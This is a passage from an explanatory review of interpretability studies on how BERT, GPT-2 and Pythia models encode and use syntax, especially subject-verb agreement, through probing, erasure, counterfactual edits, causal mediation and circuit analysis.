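Probes decode the start of a phrase and the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) about equally accurately. Erasing part of speech lowered BERT's performance by 23.7 points, of which random deletion explains only 2.4, while erasing phrase starts lowered it by less than one point. Elazar and colleagues also ran a version in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. In that version, the rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and BERT's performance after its erasure was only about 0.09 (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the contrast between part of speech and phrase starts is better evidence that decoding a property doesn't show whether the model uses it.

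The layers where a property is easiest to read can also differ from those where it matters most. For blanked words, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Phrase boundaries mattered slightly more in layers 5 to 7 than in the last layer, so BERT may have finished using them by then.

Erasing part of speech mostly hurt BERT's predictions of grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". This is what one would expect if BERT uses part of speech mainly to predict which kind of word belongs in the blank.

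The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks. Each round of probing deletes one direction for each of the 41 labels. When the word was masked, 20 rounds deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 numbers in the activation. Nothing remained, so deleting random directions lowered accuracy by exactly as much. When BERT could see the word, erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting random directions lowered it to 12.3%. These figures hardly support Elazar and colleagues' claim that dependency labels matter for predicting words.

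They also checked whether the erasure had removed other information by giving BERT the correct label back and retraining the part of the network after the edit. With the coarse part of speech restored, accuracy on blanked words rose to 66.5%, above the intact model's 57.0%. With dependency labels restored, it reached only 20.5%. They take a full recovery as evidence that the erasure removed little else, but knowing that a missing word is a determiner makes it easier to guess, so the restored label could compensate for unrelated damage.

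### Where BERT keeps the subject's number

Number is an easier target than part of speech because it has two values and a clear role in the sentence. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) blanked out the verb in the Wikipedia agreement sentences from Linzen and colleagues' 2016 study. They then erased number at one layer of BERT-base, either at the subject or at the blank. The table gives the resulting loss of agreement accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word's embedding.

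| Number erased at | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The blank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting random directions lowered performance by up to 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point elsewhere. BERT therefore depends on the subject's activation in the lower layers and on the blank's in the upper ones. In the layers between, 7 to 9, erasing number at either position alone does little harm. BERT must still encode the number somewhere, since it goes on to choose the right verb.

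Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to study how information about number reaches the verb. Preventing the blank where the verb belongs from attending directly to the subject, over a range of layers, lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points. Preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40, so much of the information about number reaches the verb through other words. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect, so no one layer is essential for the transfer.

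Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently on nouns and on verbs. At the subject, erasing directions learned from verbs did not harm BERT's verb agreement. At the masked verb, erasing directions learned from nouns hardly harmed it. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs predicts number almost perfectly for either, so its accuracy does not reveal the difference.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead of erasing it. They used the iterative method to find up to eight directions for number in BERT-base and edited activations as follows:

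- edited activation = h − α × (the part of h along the number directions)

Setting α to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 should reverse it. If the edit writes in the opposite number, BERT should choose wrongly between "is" and "are" in nearly all the sentences, whereas if it only destroyed information, BERT would choose at random and get about half of them right.

The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb. With α = 5 and eight directions, editing every position at layer 8 raised BERT's error rate from 8.3% to 84.6%. Collateral damage alone is unlikely to cause such consistent errors. Editing only the subject's position at layer 8 left 57.5% of the verbs correct, which fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that information about the subject's number has spread to other words by that layer.

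How far information about the subject's number spreads depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and editing it in any layer up to 6 made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Editing "author" had no effect there, even when "admires" was edited too.

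In layers 10 to 12, even edits at every position failed when Hao and Linzen used directions learned from subjects. When they learned the directions from the verb's position instead, the edit at layer 12 left only 7.6% of verbs correct. BERT therefore still used a linear code for number at that layer, but they had trained the first probes on a position that it no longer used.

The main results also held for 25 versions of BERT trained from different random weights. However, the edit is strong enough that it may produce activations far from any BERT computes on its own. With α = 5, it reverses the sign of the part of the activation that encodes number and makes it four times as large. Hao and Linzen checked for side effects by applying the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same edit along eight random directions raised perplexity,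 a measure of how badly a model predicts words, by a factor of 52.8. Part of this difference may arise because the activations of words without number have only a small component along the number directions, so the edit changes them little. The test sentences also all followed the same template, so other cues could influence the verb in ordinary text.

### Inside or outside the clause

These experiments change the grammatical number that a model has stored, but not how it selects the noun that determines that number. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank belongs to the main clause, so the verb agrees with "skater". If the blank were inside the relative clause, the verb would agree with "officers". *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses this distinction by altering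 its representation of the blank to place it on the other side of the clause boundary.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. "Book" is inside in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, which doesn't show number here, so the probes could not just learn agreement. The iterative method gave eight directions. To mark a blank as inside the clause, they gave its component along each direction the sign for "inside" and multiplied it by 4. To mark it as outside, they used the opposite signs.

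Before the edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb form about 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Marking the blank as inside the relative clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the share by at most 2 points, since BERT had already represented most blanks correctly. Among sentences that BERT had got wrong before the edit, the reduction reached 16 points. Neither edit made a significant difference when the two nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

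Probes could find the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8, changed the verb as predicted. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent relative clauses partly in a shared way and partly in ways specific to each type. BERT-large and three smaller versions responded similarly, but the smallest, with two layers, did not.

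The edit thus shifts agreement towards the other noun without changing the sentence, but the effect is modest. Even after the strongest edit, BERT-base still assigned most of the probability to the correct form. It may have other ways of finding the subject, or the eight directions may capture only part of its representation of the clause.

### Moving a sentence from one tree to another

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited whole syntax trees rather than a single yes-or-no distinction such as a clause boundary. They used ambiguous sentences, each with two correct trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "was", if only the dog is falling, or "were", if the woman saw that both were. They chose one of the two trees, shifted the activations to bring a structural probe's output closer to it, and checked whether the probabilities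 of "was" and "were" changed as that tree requires. Some of their probes predicted the distances between words in the tree, and others predicted each word's depth. The method extends the one Giulianelli and colleagues had used to correct grammatical number in an LSTM.

They tested two versions of BERT with 24 layers, one trained to fill in blanks and one further trained to answer questions. In the version that fills in blanks, distance probes guided edits that changed the predictions. Across many middle layers, edits toward the tree with a joint subject made plural verbs more probable than edits toward the other tree did. Nonlinear probes with several layers worked better than the linear one. Edits guided by depth probes had no consistent effect, although these probes were accurate too.

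The question-answering version had to answer "Who was desperate?" about "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", in which either the men alone or both groups could be desperate. Edits made with either kind of probe changed the tree that the probe recovered, but did not systematically change the model's answer. Tucker and colleagues suspected that the model no longer used syntax after the extra training.

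A year later, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offered another explanation. An activation may contain two copies of the same syntactic information, with the probe reading one and the model using the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes only the copy that the model doesn't use. In the two-number network above, suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate. Reversing its sign turns "keys" from (3, 1) into (−3, 1). The probe now outputs "singular", but a model that reads the second coordinate, which is still 1, treats the noun as plural.

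They looked for such copies in layer 4 of BERT-base by estimating how much information each half of the activation contains about a word's depth in the tree. In the version that fills in blanks, the first half contained 2.2 nats and the second half 2.6 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The whole activation contained only 2.7, so most of the information in one half is also in the other.

They addressed this by randomly setting some of the probe's inputs to zero during training, a technique called *dropout*. Because any input may be missing, the probe has to learn to use every copy of the syntactic information, so an edit guided by the probe changes all of them.

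With dropout, edits made using depth probes also changed the output of the version of BERT that fills in blanks. The question-answering version now responded too, on all three kinds of ambiguous sentence and most clearly on coordinated ones. Moving its activations towards the correct tree improved its answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" Edits towards the two trees pushed the output in opposite directions, so a general disturbance wouldn't explain these results. Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees, so the probe with the best attachment score is not necessarily the best guide to what the model uses.

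Two other versions of BERT, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did not respond. One had also been trained on examples designed to penalise shortcuts, and it was right on 99% of test items such as whether "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". Moving its activations towards the correct tree made no significant difference to its accuracy. It may reach its answers without a tree, or use one in a form that the probes missed. The ambiguous test sentences were uninformative because both versions gave the same answer to every one.

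### Trees for unfinished sentences

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 reads from left to right and must predict the next word before the syntax tree is complete. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to recover such partial trees from GPT-2.

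Their probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of unattached pieces of the tree. At each step, the parser either attaches one of the top two pieces to the other or adds the next word to the stack. For "the dog", it puts both words on the stack and then attaches "the" to "dog". In the ambiguous sentence, the crucial decision is whether to attach "party" to "left". One probe makes these decisions from distances and depths like those of the structural probe. Another passes the activations of the top two words through a small neural network. A third has no explicit stack and uses attention over all the earlier words.

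Eisape and colleagues then shifted GPT-2's activations towards one partial tree or the other before it predicted the next word. Edits guided by the small neural network made the matching continuations more probable in both the smallest GPT-2 and the largest, GPT-2 XL. The effects were mostly small. The biggest was at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations like "went on" became about eight times as probable, though the paper also gives this effect as 3 nats, which would be about twentyfold. The other two probes failed to steer the output as predicted, although one of them, tried only on the small model, had predicted the parser's individual steps best.

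They conclude that GPT-2 may have learned something like a stack, partly because a probe without a stack recovered less accurate trees. However, the probe's parsing procedure maintains the stack outside GPT-2 and uses only the model's activations for the two words on top. The successful edits are evidence that GPT-2 represents whether two words are linked and uses this to predict what comes next, but not that it stores unattached words in a stack.

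Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied the same kind of ambiguity without choosing a parser in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to represent an activation with a few active features out of many, here 32,768. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they searched for the features that most influenced the model's prediction of what follows "After the politician signed the bill". "The bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma follows, and the subject of a new clause if "was" follows. They labelled the features they found by hand, using the texts that activated each one most strongly. Many in the upper layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. Most in the lower layers responded to a single word, and even a feature for "the" affected which reading the model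 preferred.

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Pythia normally prefers the comma, but preferred "was" after this edit. For sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where it normally prefers "was", the opposite edit made it prefer a full stop. Changing equally many random features had no such effect. The edit was strong, though, since the relevant features averaged only 0.27 to 0.41 in ambiguous sentences. The selected features also don't account for the whole computation. On a scale where 1 means they reproduce the model's full preference, they scored 3.48 for the first kind of sentence and 0.20 for the second.

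In the unedited model, features for both readings were active at the same time. Probes like those of Eisape and colleagues also gave both readings a substantial probability, and the same features drove the probes' output. Both methods therefore indicate that the model keeps both analyses available until a later word decides between them.

The larger Gemma-2-2b, from Google, does not seem to use its syntactic features for every task that might need them. Hanna and Mueller asked it questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the answer is no. It answered 71% to 83% correctly, depending on the type of sentence. But almost none of the features that influenced its answers had also influenced its next-word predictions, and changing its subject and object features made little difference to its answers. The most influential features favoured "yes"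 or "no" in general. A model can represent syntax and still answer a question in some other way, as with the versions of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

### Attention between linked words

Trees might also show up in the attention heads, which control the exchange of information between words. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Kevin Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with annotated dependency relations. Some heads specialised in one relation, such as that between a verb and its direct object, a noun and its determiner, or a preposition and its object, and identified it with more than 75% accuracy. Hanna and Mueller note that researchers have found no head that parses sentences in general.

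A match between an attention head and a syntactic relation is still only a correlation. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this attention matters by changing how BERT learns. In normal training, heads came to follow dependencies during a brief period in which the model's prediction error also fell steeply, and the model then got better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that discouraged attention between syntactically linked words. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical abilities, but a model trained with it only briefly did better than one trained normally. Chen and colleagues explain that attention to linked words is useful, but learning it early can crowd out other useful strategies.

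The experiment shows that BERT needs attention between linked words to learn grammar well. It is weaker evidence that the heads represent dependency relations, because the penalty also blocks the most direct route for a verb to get information from its subject or object. Any procedure that relied on that route would suffer, whether or not the model treated the two words as parts of a tree.

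## Tracing subject-verb agreement through transformer components

Erasing or reversing information about grammatical number in a layer of BERT shows where in the network that information matters, but not which components put it there. A transformer has hundreds of attention heads and often hundreds of thousands of neurons, and any of them could contribute to the choice between "is" and "are". Researchers borrowed a method from medical statistics to measure each one's contribution.

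### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain the method with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, the *mediator*. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the input text, the outcome is the model's prediction, and every neuron or attention head is a possible mediator. Researchers can run the same model on both versions of a sentence, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

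Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied it to agreement. The outcome, y, is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. For "The key to the cabinet", y is p("are")/p("is"). The treatment replaces "key" with "keys". The probabilities below are invented.

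| Input | One neuron's value | p("are") | p("is") | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | its own | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| The keys to the cabinet | its own | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| The key to the cabinet | copied from "keys" | 2% | 16% | 0.125 |
| The keys to the cabinet | copied from "key" | 9.6% | 2% | 4.8 |

Each effect is the relative change in y compared with the first row:

- total effect (change the text) = 12/0.05 − 1 = 239
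- indirect effect (change only the neuron) = 0.125/0.05 − 1 = 1.5
- direct effect (change the text but keep the neuron as it was) = 4.8/0.05 − 1 = 95

Activation patching on a single neuron measures its indirect effect. In this example, the neuron multiplies the odds of "are" by 2.5 whichever sentence the model reads. Because contributions to a ratio multiply, its indirect effect looks negligible beside the total effect of 239, and the direct and indirect effects together fall far short of that total. On a logarithmic scale, the neuron accounts for 0.92 of 5.48, or 17%. For gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised them in a non-linear network. Later studies of agreement mostly use logarithms.

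### Verbs next to their subjects and verbs further away

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses" or, inside a relative clause, "The friend that the lawyers like". In the other four, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb.

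When the verb was next to its subject, total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, depending on model size. Models with random weights scored near zero. Adverbs raised the effect, probably because they signal that a verb is coming, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses lowered it. The kind of material between subject and verb therefore mattered more than its length. Larger models didn't have larger effects, although they choose the right verb form more often.

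Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effect of every neuron and averaged the strongest 5% in each layer. When the subject was next to the verb, these effects grew steadily towards the top layer. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two distinct mechanisms, which they compare to the short-range and long-range units in Lakretz's LSTM.

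Part of the contrast may only reflect the subject's position in the prompt. Top-layer neurons at the last word feed directly into the prediction, so zero effects in that layer suggest that the swaps changed neurons at the subject. When the subject is the last word, such a change can affect the prediction from any layer. When other words follow the subject, attention has to carry the change to a later position, which is impossible after the last attention layer. One mechanism could therefore produce both patterns. XLNet's results fit this explanation. It showed the pattern for separated subjects in all the structures, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to its training on reordered text. But XLNet also predicts each word from a position reserved for that word, so its subject is never at the prediction position.

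There is also some evidence of a real difference. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Pythia-70m that helps the model produce plural verbs, but only when other words separate the verb from its subject.

Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether similar structures share neurons. They rated how similar each pair of structures was by linguistic criteria, such as whether both contain a relative clause, and compared these ratings with the overlap between the two structures' strongest neurons. The overlap resembled the ratings most closely in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, and the resemblance is weaker in a typical layer.

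### Do attention heads that look at the subject matter?

The same swaps gave no clear result for attention heads, as some heads pushed towards the right verb and others away from it, and the effects nearly cancelled out. This is puzzling, because GPT-2 has heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects, and a transformer can move information about the subject's number from the position of "keys" to that of "cabinet" only through attention.

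Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four such heads in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentence beginnings like "The woman by the window is" and compared the probability of "amused", which suits the woman, with that of "dusty", which suits the window. Their score is 1 if the model behaves as though "woman" were the only noun and 0 if it behaves as though "window" were. The unaltered model scored 0.94. When they forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "window", the score fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

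In 12% of Timkey and Linzen's simulations, random sets of four other heads had a larger effect on this score than the subject heads did, which is above their 5% threshold for significance. On a second measure, which covered the probabilities of all possible next words, random sets had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations, just under the threshold. They suggest that the information about the subject is also available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered earlier in training and have since lost their function.

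The test concerns what follows the verb, but a head that helps choose between "is" and "are" has to act one word earlier. The result therefore doesn't rule out a head that is important for agreement. It does show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its influence.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on artificial agreement sentences that leave no other clue to the subject's number. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. The fourth network sent some of the number information through the first layer, and it failed only when this attention was blocked in both layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it has many more ways to compensate.

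### Circuits of features and circuits of neurons

Measuring the effect of each component separately doesn't show how the components work together, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that produces most of a behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for agreement circuits in Pythia-70m, using the features of sparse autoencoders as components.

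For each feature, they wanted the change in m = log p("are") − log p("is") when the feature takes its value from the other sentence of a minimal pair. Making every such swap would take too long, so they estimated the result from the gradient, which measures how fast m changes as the feature changes:

- estimated effect = gradient of m × (value in the source − value in the base)

They kept the features with large estimated effects and tested the resulting circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average:

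- faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the whole model − m with everything averaged)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the preference, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. People also found the agreement features easier to interpret, giving them an average of 62 points out of 100, against 30 for neurons.

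Marks and colleagues examined one circuit in Pythia-70m in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does". In one of its two pathways, features in the embeddings and MLPs detect the number of the main subject and generally promote verbs that match it. In the other, features that respond to the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause help move the subject's number to the end of that phrase or clause. Largely the same circuit handles agreement across a prepositional phrase, so the model processes the two structures in mostly the same way, although grammars distinguish them.

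The circuit includes only 86 components, to keep it small enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference. Some of the components are error terms, the parts of activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and nobody can say what these represent.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether the autoencoders are needed. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, a vector that mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before this mixing. The MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that the output's coordinates lack. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

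Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating effects with RelP, a better method that replaces the network's non-linear operations with linear approximations when it computes the gradient. *RelP* (2025) also tested the method on agreement circuits in Pythia-70m. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama was almost perfectly faithful, about as faithful as one made of autoencoder features. The earlier impression that agreement involves thousands of neurons came largely from the choice of components and the way of scoring them. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 200 neurons are still too many for a person to read, and a circuit made only of neurons leaves out the attention heads that move number information from one word to another.

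### One head and 18 neurons

Yao and colleagues combined both kinds of component in the fullest account so far of how a transformer computes agreement. They searched for a circuit in the fully trained pythia-1b using 400 minimal pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", then tested it on 192 new pairs. Half of the distractor nouns were singular and half plural.

They ranked neurons with RelP and added a few by hand, which gave 21 candidates, then dropped the three whose removal mattered least. The other 18 work with a single attention head, head 7 of layer 13 (L13 H7; layers are numbered 0 to 15). Ten are in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and eight are in layers 14 and 15 at the last word before the verb.

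The unaltered model's agreement gap, a log-ratio, is 3.48 on the base sentences, so the right form is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the source sentences, in which the subject has the other number, the gap is −3.48 because the favoured form is reversed. To measure how necessary the circuit is, Yao and colleagues replaced all its activations with their averages, and the gap fell to 0.76:

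- necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

To measure whether it is sufficient, they replaced its activations with those from the source sentence, and the gap went to −2.29:

- sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

The model still favours the right form by about two to one after the first edit, but favours the wrong form by about ten to one after the second. Treating all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions this way, together with L13 H7, gives 83% and 88%. The 18 neurons therefore account for nearly all of the effect that those layers have through this head.

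The head alone accounts for 67% on one measure and 68% on the other. Distributed alignment search found a single direction in its 256-dimensional output that carries grammatical number. Editing only that direction gave 71% on both measures. Averaging the other 255 dimensions raised the gap slightly, to 3.64, so they contribute nothing to agreement and may slightly hinder it.

Yao and colleagues used judgement in selecting the circuit and don't claim that it is the smallest or best one. When they left its 18 neurons alone and replaced the values of the other neurons in those layers and positions with those from unrelated sentences, the average gap stayed between 3.5 and 3.7, whether or not the unrelated subject had the same grammatical number as the original.

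### How the circuit compares with the three-step outline

The neurons at the subject, the attention head, and the later neurons correspond to the outline's three steps, but in each step the model does something that the grammatical rule gave no reason to expect.

**Storing the number.** All ten of the circuit's neurons at the subject are plural detectors, whereas Lakretz's English LSTM has separate singular and plural units. One of the ten, in layer 9, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns. At this stage, the circuit represents a singular noun much like a word without number, although a grammar treats singular and plural as two values of one property.

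Linguists call this arrangement *privative*, meaning that a feature is either present or absent, as opposed to a binary feature, which has two marked values. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reaches the same conclusion about Pythia-70m by a different method. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them had the reverse effect, but intervening on the corresponding singular features worked less well. Results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b were similar. English marks most nouns this way, with an "-s" for plural and nothing for singular, so the models may simply have learned this written pattern. Languages that mark both numbers would be a useful test.

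The circuit also starts after recognition. Yao and colleagues left out the MLP in layer 0 because averaging its output at the subject damaged the model's predictions far more than the same edit in layer 5. They suggest this first MLP constructs the subject's grammatical number and the circuit only amplifies and moves it.

**Carrying the number.** L13 H7 reads from the preposition as well as the subject, whereas the outline has the head read only from the subject. When Yao and colleagues swapped only what the head reads from the subject, sufficiency was 0.38, and when they swapped only what it reads from the preposition, it was 0.18. Some information about the subject's number has therefore moved to "near" by layer 13, much as it spreads to other words in BERT. A second head, L15 H2, carries a weaker copy of the signal. The 18-neuron circuit includes neither this head nor the neurons at the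 preposition, which helps explain why removing the circuit doesn't bring the gap to zero.

Three of the eight neurons at the end promote the right verb form. The strongest is active after plural subjects, where it raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers that of "is", "was" and "has". The other two are active after singular subjects. The absence of a plural signal at the subject thus leads these two neurons to promote singular verbs.

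The remaining five neurons push against agreement. Removing any one of them widens the gap by 3 to 7%, and removing all five widens it by about 25%, which raises the odds of the right form from about 32 to 1 to about 77 to 1. Yao and colleagues don't explain why the model has these neurons. They may keep the model from being overconfident, since real text contains agreement errors and the training loss is high whenever the model gives a very low probability to the word that actually follows. To test this, one could remove the neurons and measure the model's loss on ordinary text.

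The circuit does not explain how the model picks the right noun. Yao and colleagues measured the plural detectors on single nouns after "The", where they responded to plural nouns in general, so they may also respond to "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". If they do, the choice depends on where L13 H7 attends, which the circuit does not explain either. Of the components found in these studies, the phrase-boundary features in Pythia-70m come closest to one that could help with the choice.

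### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues tested the same 19 components on sentence types they had not used in the search. The WikiText row uses 80 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, which they turned into minimal pairs by hand. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Sentence type | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
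| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Adjacent verb | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 4.33 | – | 85% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | 3.70 | – | 42% |

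The circuit also works with 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). Activations from one sentence type can control the verb in another. Values from relative-clause sentences moved the gap in prepositional-phrase sentences 95 to 97% of the way to the source. But values from sentences with an adjacent verb transferred poorly to the other types, at 53 to 59%. This fits a partial version of Finlayson's claim, in which the same components take part in both cases but don't carry quite the same signal.

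The sentences with an opening phrase help rule out the first-noun shortcut. Their opening nouns, such as "office", are singular, but the model still prefers plural verbs when the subject is "guards".

The circuit fails when an adverb stands just before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", the swap moves the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still prefers the form that matches the original subject. The unaltered model handles these sentences as well as the others, so other components must be selecting the verb form. Adding adjectives, by contrast, left sufficiency between 83 and 88%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the circuit's final neurons work only when the prediction follows a noun phrase. They haven't looked for the neurons that replace them after an adverb.

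In English grammar, the same agreement rule applies whatever word comes just before the verb. Pythia-1b, however, seems to have at least two sets of neurons that produce the verb form, depending on that word. It isn't yet clear whether the preceding word affects only these last neurons or the head as well. Swapping only the head's number direction in sentences with an adverb would help settle this.

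### A mechanism that changes while behaviour stays the same

The Pythia models come with copies saved throughout their 143,000 training steps, so Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit from the start of training. They tracked one run of pythia-1b and ten runs of the smaller, 24-layer pythia-410m, each starting from different random weights. A model passed a minimal pair only if it chose the right verb in both sentences.

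At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs and so passed almost no pairs. By step 2,000, pythia-1b passed 99.0% of pairs, and the smaller models passed a median of 96.9%. By the end of training, these rates had fallen slightly to 94.8% and 91.7%. All of pythia-1b's errors at the end of training were on sentences with an attractor.

The components behind this stable behaviour changed considerably. The table below shows the changes in pythia-1b. The second column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject, taken in order of RelP score, needed for necessity and sufficiency both to reach 50%. The remaining columns give the lower of necessity and sufficiency for each head on its own.

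| Training step | Neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the reduction in neurons took place after the model had learned agreement, and most of the neurons that remained were ones it had used before. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set. Early on, most of these neurons' influence went through head L15 H7, but by the end most of it went through L13 H7. Yao and colleagues showed this by swapping a neuron's activation while holding one head's input from the subject fixed. Whatever part of the effect disappears must pass through that head.

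The move affects which neurons can use the number information. In Pythia models, a layer's MLP runs in parallel with its attention heads and can't use their output. A head in layer 15, the last layer, therefore affects the prediction only directly, while neurons in layers 14 and 15 can still use the output of a head in layer 13. The eight neurons at the end of the final circuit couldn't have responded to L15 H7.

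Results from the smaller models don't support the idea that training favours heads that leave room for such neurons. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of them, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

The number of neurons at the subject fell more consistently. In the eight ordinary runs, it dropped from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two runs had sudden jumps in training error, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000. In one, the jump hardly affected agreement, yet none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. The other lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, and it still needed 255 neurons at the end. Networks that give nearly the same answers, including one network at two points in its training, can thus rely on entirely different neurons.

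Yao and colleagues propose that the circuits shrink because a scattered set of features that happened to be useful forms first and serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit. They have not tested this explanation. Agreement circuits also change during training in BLOOM, a multilingual model. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports that its circuits for different languages tend to become more alike.

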